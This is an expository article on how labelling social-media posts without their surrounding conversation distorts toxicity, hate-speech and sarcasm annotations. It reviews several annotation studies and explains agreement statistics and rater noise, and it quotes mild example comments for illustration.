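# Labelling posts for harm and sarcasm without their context, and what context metadata can fix

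## How a post gets its label, and where its context is lost

Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, learn to recognise harmful or sarcastic posts from examples that people have labelled. Researchers collect posts from a platform, pay several people (annotators) to judge each one, and publish the posts and judgements as a dataset. Other researchers then use the dataset to train and test classifiers. In most such datasets, the annotators saw each post alone, without even the message it answered, so their labels are context-free. Annotators who also see some of the surrounding conversation or setting produce in-context labels, which sometimes differ from context-free ones. One proposed fix is to store context metadata with every post, such as its date, its community, the speaker's role and links to neighbouring comments.

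Context-free labels affect other systems through the models trained on them. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, used such labels to train Perspective API, a free scoring service that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used its scores to filter language models' training text in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the datasets and models built with its scores will outlast it.

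### From thread to gold label

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the comment "Keep the hell out", posted in reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" The comment is a film title, but without the question it reads as a rude order to go away. Researchers in this area call the comment that needs a label the target comment, the message it replies to the parent comment, and a post with all the replies under it a thread.

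Building a dataset starts with sampling comments, which is difficult because harmful ones are rare. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, started from 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They drew 37,611 at random, but annotators judged fewer than 1% of them to be personal attacks, too few to train on. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. About 17% of those were attacks. The researchers didn't show annotators that these users had been blocked, though they had used that fact to select the comments.

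The next step is to extract each post from its page. A Wikipedia discussion page is one long editable document, so Wulczyn and colleagues compared successive versions of each page and treated the text each edit added as a comment. They also stripped out the formatting, leaving only a string of words.

Annotators then see the string. The best-known collection of this kind comes from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how annotators labelled 1.8 million comments from the archive as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The annotation item is whatever an annotator has on the screen to judge. Here it would be "Keep the hell out" and the four options.

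Researchers check the annotators' work. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, made each recruit pass a ten-question test, mixed more test questions in with the real ones, and removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. These checks catch people who click at random, but they don't help a careful annotator who can't see the parent comment.

Finally, the researchers combine the annotators' judgements into a gold label, which everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. Suppose seven of ten annotators call "Keep the hell out" toxic. A majority vote makes the gold label "toxic", while an average makes it 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways and found that the averages worked better, even at predicting the majority vote, because they distinguish a 6–4 split from a unanimous verdict. But an average cannot show whether the three dissenters guessed at the film or just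 have a high tolerance for "hell".

Annotators also need a definition of what they are looking for. For toxicity, the usual one is Jigsaw's, which calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The second part concerns an effect on the discussion, which annotators cannot see when they are shown the comment alone. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition requires both parts, but the annotation scheme accepted either rudeness or the expected effect on its own.

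Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, whereas a toxic comment may only insult another user's spelling. Datasets define hate speech differently. The Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts from the site Gab described in *Perspectives in Play* (2025), also counts support for a hateful ideology. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Abuse* that some messages that count as hate speech under one team's guidelines are merely offensive under another's. Some problems that seem to come from missing context come from these differing definitions instead, and restoring the thread will not fix them.

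### What the cut removes

The cut takes away conversation, social setting and historical period, and each of these can settle different things about a comment.

Conversation is the text around the post being labelled. Most directly, it shows what words refer to, so a reader who sees the question knows that "hell out" means a film. It also shows whether the writer is answering a question or ordering someone away, and it can show whom a remark is aimed at by making clear who "you" or "them" is. Conversation can also make a comment look worse. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the reply "nope, I don't think so", which seems harmless until the reader learns that the parent comment was "might it be that I am sincere?"

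Social setting covers who is speaking, to whom, where and under what rules. Without the film question, "Keep the hell out" would be banter between two friends guarding a surprise party, but hostile if said to a newcomer in a neighbourhood group. The setting determines what counts as rude and often shows what the speaker intended. Xenos and colleagues give the example of an actor in a murder play, whose audience pays to hear lines that could be illegal elsewhere.

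Historical period covers what words meant, what had just happened and what people found acceptable when the author wrote. Waseem and colleagues describe forum users who used the names of ordinary technology products in place of slurs. An annotator who doesn't know the code was in use then will see a product name and miss both the slur and its target. The film example also depends slightly on period, because an annotator reading the thread decades later may never have heard of the film.

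These kinds of context overlap, and a parent comment sometimes reveals the community or the year. But restoring the parent comment still leaves other context missing. Xenos and colleagues restored only one previous comment and said they left social norms to whatever sense of acceptable behaviour their crowd workers shared.

### Why annotators came to see posts alone

Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public toxicity datasets they knew of in 2020. In seven of them the annotators had seen no context. The other three had problems of their own:

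| Source of comments | Size | What annotators saw | What other researchers could not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1,528 | Article title and earlier comments | Enough information to rebuild the threads |
| Al Jazeera | 31,633 | Article title only | Parent comments |
| Gazzetta (Greek) | 1.6 million | Whole threads, as working moderators | Plain text of the comments, and any context |

So no dataset on the list offered the text of target and parent with a link between them.

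Half of the ten datasets came from Twitter, whose rules caused much of the loss of context. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, explains that researchers could share large collections only as lists of tweet IDs. The next team had to use these to fetch the tweets again, and by then some were gone. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) put the loss at about 10.8% after ten days. In 2016, Zubiaga tried to fetch 147 million tweets collected over the previous four years and recovered 81.4%. If tweets vanished independently at that rate, a reply and its parent would both survive only about 66% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because deletions are not independent and suspending one account can remove many tweets. Platforms also tend to remove abusive tweets, which these datasets need.

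Twitter's rules do not explain why Civil Comments and Wikipedia posts were labelled without context. Xenos and colleagues were able to get the parent comments for 10,000 Civil Comments posts in 2021, but the original annotators had not seen them.

Convenience explains much of this, because context takes time to read. The parents in that sample averaged 69 words and the targets 57, so showing both more than doubles the reading. The annotator in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) checked about 600 Reddit comments an hour for personal attacks and opened the original thread only in some cases. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing all the preceding comments, workers tended to ignore them completely. The team then showed only the parent and the discussion title, and asked workers to compare the parent's toxicity with the target's so that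 they had to read the parent.

Leaving out context also had practical advantages. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately built their classifier on comment text alone, so that Wikipedia editors or journalists could test it by typing in a sentence, and so that it would work on sites other than Wikipedia. A classifier that needs a thread, an author history and a community is harder to use on another site. Once the popular tools and benchmarks all used text alone, new projects had a strong incentive to do the same. Datasets labelled in context now exist, including the Contextual Abuse Dataset (2021) and *ToxiREX* (2026), but *Context Matters* (2025) found that most research still classifies isolated posts.

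### Agreement, and why it is not correctness

Researchers usually show that a dataset's labels are reliable by reporting inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same items. The obvious method is to count matches, but this is badly misleading when one label is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for mentions of gene renaming in a text of 19,000 words, of which about 200 qualify. Two annotators who picked out completely different sets of 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text.

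Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Say two annotators label 100 comments. Both call 90 non-toxic, both call 4 toxic, and they split on the remaining 6. Raw agreement is 94%, so Dₒ is 0.06. To get Dₑ, follow the method in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, and pool all 200 labels. The pool holds 186 non-toxic labels (2 × 90 + 6) and 14 toxic ones (2 × 4 + 6). Draw two labels at random, and the chance that they differ is

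Dₑ = (2 × 186 × 14) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.131

which gives α = 1 − 0.06 / 0.131 ≈ 0.54. That can seem harsh for two people who agreed 94 times out of 100. But either annotator called a comment toxic in only ten cases, and in six of those ten the other one disagreed.

Artstein reports that computational linguists generally want a value above 0.8, though they sometimes accept less. The Wikipedia attack labels reached 0.45, which Wulczyn and colleagues describe as in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic behaviour. Different coefficients treat chance differently, so comparisons across papers need care. Xenos and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 84%, a measure that assumes guessing annotators would use every label equally often. The worked example above scores 88% on that measure instead of 54%.

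Even a high alpha would not make the labels correct because, as Artstein states, reliable annotation is necessary but not sufficient for correct annotation. If ten people see "Keep the hell out" without the film question, all ten may well call it toxic. Despite their perfect agreement, that label would be wrong for anyone who wanted to know whether the author was being hostile. Adding ten more annotators who also haven't seen the question would only make the wrong label look more certain.

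The agreement coefficient also can't be used to detect missing context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found an alpha of 0.70 for annotators with context and 0.72 for those without, and nobody could tell from those numbers which group was missing the parent comment. An overall figure can also hide low agreement on difficult items. Artstein cites a study in which four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Overall alpha was 0.79, but it was 0.10 on the character's evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. Comments whose majority label flips when the parent appears are much rarer, about one in twenty in the small experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, so overall alpha could be high however little annotators agreed on them.

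### Labelling the words or labelling the act

Whether the ten annotators were wrong depends on what the label is supposed to describe. The words "Keep the hell out" contain a mild profanity and are phrased as a command. Someone building a filter for a children's site might want to record exactly that, and a context-free label is fine for that purpose. But the author was using the words to name a film, which annotators can't tell from the words alone.

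Waseem and colleagues draw a related distinction between explicit abuse, which is plain from the literal meaning, and implicit abuse, which depends on association, sarcasm or shared knowledge. One of their examples is the reverse of the film title case. A comment that appears to praise someone's breathtaking intelligence is a sarcastic insult, written in response to a beauty contestant's poor answer.

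Wulczyn and colleagues let annotators mark an attack as "being reported or quoted", as when one user tells a moderator what another user said, but left those answers out of the study. They chose the wording of their question by testing several versions on 1,000 comments and keeping the one that produced the most agreement between annotators. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it may favour questions that people can answer from the words alone, since those are the easiest to agree on.

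A label that describes a post's words does harm when someone later reads it as a judgement of the author. The documentation for Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, warns that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Perspective gives identical text the same score wherever it appears. As a result, according to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, it marks counter speech (replies that challenge someone else's hate) as hateful and over-flags reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without the hostile meaning.

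## How the preceding conversation changes judgements of harm

Researchers can find out what annotators miss when they see a post alone by collecting two sets of labels, one from people who see only the post and one from people who also see what came before it. Six studies published between 2020 and 2023 did this. In all six, context changed some labels. In four, it made posts look slightly more harmful on balance, and in the other two it made them look much less harmful.

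### What a parent comment can reveal

Annotators can judge a reply differently when they see the comment it answers. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) gives an example from Reddit, a network of topic-based forums, where someone commented that a woman needed a chair in the face and received the reply "A brick is more effective". Annotators who saw only the reply called it neutral, and those who also saw the parent comment called it hate. Read alone, the reply could be advice on propping open a door. The parent comment shows that it compares a brick to a chair as a weapon, and so endorses violence.

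Knowing what a comment responds to can change whether annotators judge it harmful. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) describes an experiment that included a YouTube comment from the COVID-19 pandemic, "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Two annotators who saw the comment alone found it acceptable, while two who knew it was posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress labelled it violent.

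Context can also show that hostile words are a joke. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) describe a Twitter user who swears freely while rehearsing a phone call about an unanswered email, and asks for luck. Another user plays the person at the other end, swearing, announcing that they are hanging up and writing "click". Without the first tweet, the second looks like someone angrily ending a real call.

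Replies to hostility are also easy to misjudge. In the news comments that Xenos and colleagues studied, one writer asks another whether they are "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". 70% of annotators called this toxic when they saw only the reply, and none did when they also saw the parent comment, which said that certain people had ruined the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here. The reply is counter speech, but it looks like an insult on its own. A milder reply, "I'd think about finding out some facts before calling someone else ignorant, Rex", went from 80% toxic votes to 20% when annotators could see that Rex had just written "sorry for your ignorance".

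Seeing that a reply answers a rude post doesn't always make annotators judge it less harmful. The share who judged "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" harmful rose from 37% to 80% when annotators saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable". Perhaps the reply seems playful until annotators see that two people are sniping at each other.

### Net change and gross change

Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, on 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowd workers saw only the comments, while another also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Nobody could join both groups, since they might then remember a parent comment while labelling its reply alone. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged their scores and rounded to "toxic" or "not toxic".

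The group without context labelled 11 of the 250 comments toxic, and the group with context labelled 16. The labels differed on 13 comments, nine called toxic only with context and four only without it, so the difference of five between the totals understates how much the judgements changed. Those 13 comments are only 5% of the sample because almost everything on these pages is polite. The two groups agreed on just seven of the 20 comments that either group called toxic.

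The sample is too small to establish which direction of change is more common. The paper reports a statistically significant rise, using a rank test. As a simpler check, if each of the 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, they would split at least as unevenly as nine to four about 27% of the time. Better evidence comes from the team's larger dataset, in which annotators labelled 10,000 random comments alone and a different 10,000 in context. They called 59 of the first set toxic and 151 of the second, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But since no comment was in both sets, this dataset can't be used to count how many labels context changed.

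Changes in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in a larger experiment by Menini and colleagues, who collected labels for 8,018 tweets with and without context. Annotators called 1,472 tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 800 when they also saw the preceding tweets, a net fall of 672. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) counted 1,070 changed labels in the same data, 81% of them from abusive to not abusive, which works out at 871 abusive labels lost and 199 gained. Only 601 tweets were labelled abusive in both conditions, or 36% of those labelled abusive in either. On Wikipedia the equivalent figure was seven out of 20, or 35%.

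Some of this turnover would have happened without any context, because a panel's majority verdict depends partly on which three readers are on it. Suppose 40% of all readers would call a certain tweet abusive, whether or not they had seen the thread. Two panels of three drawn at random from those readers would reach different majority verdicts 46% of the time. So the gross count overstates the effect of context, while the net count understates it.

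### Swearing that isn't abuse

Menini and colleagues started with an older collection of about 100,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled without context. They used the tweet IDs to fetch the tweets that were still available and kept those with at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then read each tweet with all the preceding tweets the team had recovered and labelled it. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without the preceding ones. In each round, three people judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

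The share of abusive tweets was 18% alone and 10% in context. The researchers suspected that annotators without context were reacting to swear words, so they checked every tweet against a list of profanities and calculated the phi coefficient, a measure of association between two yes-or-no properties:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of tweets that are both profane and abusive, b the number that are only profane, c the number that are only abusive, and d the number that are neither. Phi would be 1 if annotators called every profane tweet abusive and no others, and 0 if swearing made no difference to the label.

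The phi correlation between profanity and a label of "abusive" was 0.77 when annotators labelled tweets without context and 0.39 when they saw the context. Part of that drop occurs because phi cannot reach 1 unless the two properties are equally common. If 18% of the tweets contained profanity, for instance, and annotators called only 10% of them abusive, phi could be no higher than about 0.7, which is still well above 0.39. Annotators without context mostly applied "abusive" to tweets that contained a swear word, while those with context could often see that the writer was swearing for emphasis or among friends.

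The paper also reports that the longer the context, the fewer tweets annotators found abusive. Its own counts suggest a less interesting explanation for much of this:

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive alone | Abusive in context | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 8.4 |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 8.5 |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 7.9 |

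People who couldn't see the threads labelled a smaller share of tweets as abusive when the tweets came from long threads, perhaps because long exchanges are friendlier or because abusive ones end sooner. Context lowered that share by about the same number of percentage points at every thread length. However, it removed 56% of the abuse labels in the longest threads and 42% in the shortest, so the extra context may have helped somewhat.

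One of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and sorted them by cause. In 55% of cases, the context was necessary for judging the tweet. In another 21%, the annotators who saw the tweet alone had made a mistake that its own words should have prevented. In 10%, the annotators who had the context made the mistake, and the tone of the conversation may have misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear either way, so both labels were arbitrary. This is one person's judgement, and a second reader would surely have moved some tweets between categories. But if it's roughly right, context was necessary for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the dataset, compared with the 13% whose labels changed.

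The team then examined 250 of the changed tweets, leaving out the arbitrary cases. When a label went from toxic to non-toxic, the surrounding conversation was usually neutral (69% of cases). In one example, a reply to a news item about a missing man found inside a python, the writer swears about snakes while cheering on the mongooses that attack them. Of the tweets that went from non-toxic to toxic, the largest group (42%) appeared in negative conversations, often about politics. Sarcasm accounted for about 13%.

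### Context sensitivity and rater noise

A majority label hides small shifts in opinion, such as a drop from nine toxic votes in ten to six. Xenos and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the difference between the share of annotators who call a post toxic without its parent and the share who do so with it, which they call context sensitivity. For a post p,

δ(p) = s_alone(p) − s_context(p)

where each s is the fraction of annotators who found the post toxic. A positive δ means that the post looked worse alone. For the question about bigotry, δ is 0.70 − 0 = 0.70, and for the "tattle tale" comment it is about −0.43.

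The researchers drew 10,000 posts at random from the Civil Comments archive, which had already been labelled without context, and paid five new annotators per post to judge each one with its parent comment shown above it. The share of annotators who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Most of these changes did not affect the final label. When the researchers converted the shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of posts kept the label they had.

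The figure of one third mostly reflects rater noise. If exactly 20% of all possible readers would call a post toxic, with or without the parent, its true context sensitivity is zero. But suppose ten readers rate it in one condition and five in the other, the numbers that Xenos and colleagues give. The two shares match only if twice as many of the ten as of the five call the post toxic. That happens about 18% of the time, so the score will appear to change in the other 82%.

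The archive probably had fewer than ten raters per post. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, rebuilt its reply threads and found a median of four raters per comment, with exactly four for 66% of comments. Xenos and colleagues also print examples with context-free shares of 36.6% and 83.3%, which ten raters cannot produce, so not every post had ten. With four raters in one condition and five in the other, the shares can match only at 0% or 100%. Any post that split either panel will therefore seem context-sensitive, and the imaginary 20% post will seem so 87% of the time.

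Later in the paper, Xenos and colleagues allowed for noise by counting a post as context-sensitive only if the difference exceeded the sum of the two panels' standard errors. Of 250 random posts, 43 (17%) met this threshold. Differences that large still arise by chance fairly often with such small panels, so the real proportion is probably lower.

Noise doesn't explain why falls outnumbered rises by 2.5 to 1, though. With noise alone, the score of the imaginary post with four raters and then five would fall 47% of the time and rise 39% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The parent comments may have lowered the scores, but so may the change of annotators. The context-free labels came from an earlier project with other annotators, and the new ones came from people whom the crowdsourcing company Appen rated as highly accurate. To separate the two causes, the team would have needed the new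 annotators to label some posts without the parent comments too.

The cut-off matters too. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, and on 9,903 of these posts the toxic share dropped from 7.2% to 1.2%. That net change of 6 percentage points is larger than the 5.3% of labels that changed at all in the original analysis, so the two teams must have used different cut-offs. Ties are a likely reason for the larger change. A panel of four can split two against two, which counts as toxic under the "at least half" rule, but a panel of five cannot tie. The imaginary post that each rater has a 20% chance of calling toxic would be labelled toxic 18% of the time with four raters and 6% with five. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if the parent comments had no effect.

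### Counter speech mistaken for hate

The experiments above used two labels, with no separate label for a reply that is hostile because it opposes hate. Yu and colleagues used three: hate, counter speech and neutral. They searched Reddit for comments containing words from two lists of hateful terms. They used each comment both as a target, paired with its own parent, and as the parent of each of its replies. This produced 6,846 pairs. A group of 375 crowd workers saw the parent first and had to wait a few seconds before the target appeared, so that they would read both in order. A separate group of 299 saw only the targets.

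Their main table shows how the two sets of labels relate:

| Label with the parent shown | Hate alone | Counter speech alone | Neutral alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter speech | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the first row covers the comments that were labelled hate in context and gives the labels they received alone. Without the parent comment, 34.2% of them were labelled neutral. The paper reverses this when it describes 34.2% of hateful comments as becoming neutral once annotators saw the parent.

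The abstract also wrongly says that judgements changed for "most comments". With context, annotators labelled 28% of the comments as hate, 23% as counter speech and 49% as neutral. Weighting the rows by those shares gives a change in about 38% of labels, and the paper's conclusion gives 38.3%. Some of those changes will again be rater noise. The researchers divided the corpus into 4,751 pairs on which annotators agreed reasonably well and 2,095 on which they didn't, but give only one overall figure for changed labels. If the changes are concentrated in the less reliable pairs, context matters less than the 38% figure suggests.

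Under the same weighting, annotators who saw no context labelled about 25% of comments as hate, 12% as counter speech and 63% as neutral. When annotators saw the parents, the share labelled as hate rose by only three percentage points, because about 12% of all comments gained the label and 9% lost it. Counter speech almost doubled, from 12% to 23%.

Annotators who saw only the target comment missed nearly three quarters of the counter speech. Most of what they missed looked neutral. "The poor mail carrier in that neighborhood doesn't deserve that" seems like idle sympathy, but it was a reply to a comment about a plan to foul somebody's mailbox. Another 18.7% of counter speech looked like hate. About one in six of the comments that annotators labelled hateful without context were objections to someone else's hate. A moderator who removed posts based on these labels would silence some of the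 people who were objecting.

The task design partly explains this. The guidelines define counter speech as a challenge to hate "expressed in another comment", and annotators in the second group saw no other comment. People who object to hate also tend to use its vocabulary. Among targets that contained one of the hateful search terms, 19% were counter speech. In one example, a man calls the women at his job stupid and ungrateful, and someone replies with a vulgar insult, suggesting that the women may have good reason to treat him badly. A word list would flag that reply, and so would an annotator who hadn't seen the comment it answered.

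### Whether context makes annotators agree more

If context resolves ambiguity, people who see it should agree more. Ljubešić and colleagues designed the most careful test of this. Ten master's students in Slovenia, each of whom had already labelled tens of thousands of comments, labelled 10,759 YouTube comments on pandemic videos. In the first round, they read whole discussion threads, each shown below its video. Two weeks later, they labelled the same comments in isolation and in random order. Two students judged each comment in each round, and no student saw the same comment twice, so the same people took part in both conditions but couldn't remember an earlier answer.

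The students placed each comment on a four-step scale: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.035 higher when they had the threads, and eight of the ten students agreed more with their colleagues. The improvement was clear for replies (p = 0.014) and weaker for comments that started a new exchange (p = 0.084), which makes sense because replies depend more on what came before. The gain is modest, but the study's design leaves few other explanations for it.

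Without context, the students labelled 2.5 percentage points more of the comments acceptable, and the difference was greatest for the violent category. Each comment had two labels from each round, so there are four ways to pair a label given in context with one given without it. In 62 pairings the comment was labelled violent in context and acceptable alone, and in 23 it was the reverse. Both labels were violent in only 52 pairings. These numbers are very small for a dataset of this size, and the pairings aren't independent. One comment can supply up to four of the 62, as the one about disinfecting the room with a bomb does, so all 62 could come from as few as 16 comments.

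Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, found by contrast that people agreed less when they saw the context. They collected 1,500 Reddit comments that forum moderators had removed. All were direct responses to a post, so the context was the post's title and image instead of a parent comment. The researchers divided crowd workers by gender, age or political leaning, using 500 comments for each comparison, and different people labelled the comments with and without context. With context, Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the gender experiment, from 0.22 to 0.10 in the age experiment and from 0.11 to 0.09 in the political one.

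More context can settle how a post should be read, or it can give annotators something new to disagree about. Ten experienced students from the same small country may read a thread in much the same way, whereas crowd workers with little in common may read a political meme in many different ways.

The political experiment suggests that the direction of context's effect also depends on the annotators. With context, the share of comments that the majority called toxic rose from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning annotators and from 23.4% to 31.0% among those in the centre, but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% among right-leaning annotators. Each annotator could label at most 50 comments, so as few as 30 people may have supplied the labels for each group in each condition, and a few unusual annotators could have shifted these percentages.

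Overall, the toxic share in this study rose from 28.1% to 31.1%. The paper calls this difference significant but prints "p > 0.05", which would mean it is not significant. The question was also a problem, because workers who saw the context had to say whether the whole sample, including the title and image, was toxic. They then marked which part was to blame, and marked the comment in only 81% of toxic cases. Of all individual judgements, 33.5% were toxic without context and 37.9% with it. Multiplying 37.9% by 81% gives about 31% of judgements that found the comment itself toxic, slightly less than without context. This rough calculation suggests that the increase came from workers objecting to the posts, not from judging the comments more harshly.

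### Why the studies point in different directions

| Comments | Context shown | Annotators in the two conditions | Harmful alone → in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 250 at random | Parent and title | Separate groups | 4.4% → 6.4% |
| Reddit, 6,846 near hateful terms | Parent | Separate groups | About 25% → 28% (hate only) |
| YouTube, 10,759 in pandemic threads | Whole thread and video | Same ten people | Up 2.5 points |
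| Reddit, 1,500 removed by moderators | Post title and image | Separate groups | 28.1% → 31.1% |
| Twitter, 8,018 with earlier tweets | All recovered earlier tweets | Same pool, months apart | 18.4% → 10.0% |
| News sites, 10,000 at random | Parent | Separate projects | 7.2% → 1.2% |

Later papers misreport some of these results. Ljubešić and colleagues write that Xenos and colleagues found more toxicity in context, and on that basis they treat the direction of the effect as mostly settled. The news-site experiment found less toxicity in context. Xenos and colleagues say that the Wikipedia experiment, which several of them had worked on, found fewer toxic posts in context, when it found more. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) correctly presents the Wikipedia and Twitter results as contrasting.

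Much of that contrast comes from how many posts looked harmful to begin with. Context can only clear a post that annotators would otherwise flag, and it can only incriminate one that they wouldn't. If p is the share flagged alone, c the fraction of those that context clears, and n the fraction of the rest that it newly flags, then

change in the harmful share = n(1 − p) − cp

Annotators who saw the context flagged similar shares of the posts that had not been flagged without it: nine of 239 Wikipedia comments (3.8%) and 199 of 6,546 tweets (3.0%). But only 4.4% of the Wikipedia comments had been flagged without context, compared with 18.4% of the tweets, so there were far fewer flags to remove. Annotators with context also cleared a smaller share of the flagged Wikipedia comments (36%) than of the flagged tweets (59%). If the Wikipedia rates applied to a collection in which 18.4% of comments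 were flagged without context, adding context would lower the total share flagged by about 3.6 points, instead of raising it by two as it did on Wikipedia. This is only an illustration, since the 36% rests on four comments out of 11 and both Wikipedia rates include rater noise.

The platform and the sampling method determine how many posts look harmful when read alone. People swear casually on Twitter, so many harmless tweets look abusive until they are read in context. The Twitter sample also under-represents abuse, because Menini and colleagues could recover only 38% of the tweets that the original researchers had labelled abusive, against 55% of the others. Flagrant abuse stays abusive in any context, so if more of it had survived, context would probably have cleared a smaller fraction of the flagged tweets.

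The instructions and the amount of context may also affect judgements. In the Wikipedia experiment, only the group with context had to answer an extra question about how toxic the parent comment was, which may have made its members more alert to toxicity. In the YouTube experiment, the most extreme disagreements mostly depended on the topic of the video and the mood of the whole thread, which annotators who saw only a parent comment would have missed.

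The tone of the conversation probably matters most. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that tweets tended to lose a harmful label when the conversation was neutral and gain one when it was negative. Yue and Vance found a similar pattern in news comments. Replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely as other replies to be rated toxic when raters saw them alone, and 3.36 times as likely when raters also saw the parent comment. Seeing the parent may have helped raters recognise real retaliation, or its rudeness may have made an ordinary reply seem toxic. Either way, restoring the parents should produce more harmful labels in a dataset built around hostile exchanges and fewer in one full of banter. In the Reddit sample that Yu and colleagues built from hateful terms, about 16% of the comments that hadn't looked hateful alone were labelled hateful in context, four or five times the rate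 at which context changed harmless labels to harmful ones on Wikipedia and Twitter.

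## Why sarcasm is mislabelled when a post stands alone

Sarcasm is even harder to label out of context than rudeness, because a sarcastic comment may consist entirely of kind words, while a rude one usually contains something rude. Annotators who see only the text can mistake a joke for a threat or an insult for a compliment, and some of these mistakes end up in datasets about harm.

### What a reader needs to recognise sarcasm

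To recognise sarcasm, a reader has to know what the words literally mean, what situation they clash with, and roughly what the author believes. Some posts supply all of this. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) gives the example "I love waiting at the doctor's office for hours". The post names the situation, and since almost nobody enjoys a long wait, a stranger can guess the author's real opinion.

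Often, though, the situation a sarcastic post refers to is described in someone else's post. Another of their examples is the tweet "awesome one more reason to feel really great about flying", which replies to a tweet explaining that window shades stay open during take-off and landing so that people can see if there is a fire. Without that tweet, the reply could come from a passenger who has just had a free upgrade.

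The author's beliefs are the hardest context to recover, because they may not appear anywhere in the thread. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, describe a Reddit comment that congratulates Senator Ted Cruz on his "great idea" of a "talkathon" and adds that it made the Republicans look sane. The forum alone suggests sincere praise, because it was for conservatives, Cruz's own side. But the commenter had repeatedly mocked Cruz in earlier comments. All three annotators asked for more context and then decided the comment was ironic, a word Wallace and colleagues use to mean roughly what others call sarcastic.

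### What annotators do when they can ask for context

Wallace and colleagues had three university students label 3,020 comments from six Reddit forums on politics, religion and technology. After recording a first guess, the students could press a button to see the thread, the web page under discussion or the author's earlier comments. On average they asked for context on 30% of comments, but one student asked for it on 12% and another on 56%, so the average depends heavily on who the annotators are. The odds of a request were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student eventually labelled ironic as for the rest.

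The students' guesses are more revealing than their requests. These are the totals for all three:

| Guess before seeing context | Kept the guess | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 392 | 383 |
| Not ironic | 1,067 | 106 |

Without context, these students imagined irony more often than they missed it. After seeing the context, they dropped about half of their "ironic" guesses but changed only 9% of their "not ironic" guesses. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because one student made more than half of the changes from ironic to not ironic, and the counts cover only comments that had already puzzled somebody. Still, they suggest that a lone post can mislead annotators about sarcasm in either direction.

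### Intended sarcasm, perceived sarcasm and three kinds of label

Nobody asked the Reddit authors what they had meant, so even the students' final labels record perceived sarcasm, meaning what readers other than the author judge to be sarcastic. Intended sarcasm is what the author reports having meant sarcastically. The two differ when readers miss the author's sarcasm or take a sincere remark as sarcastic.

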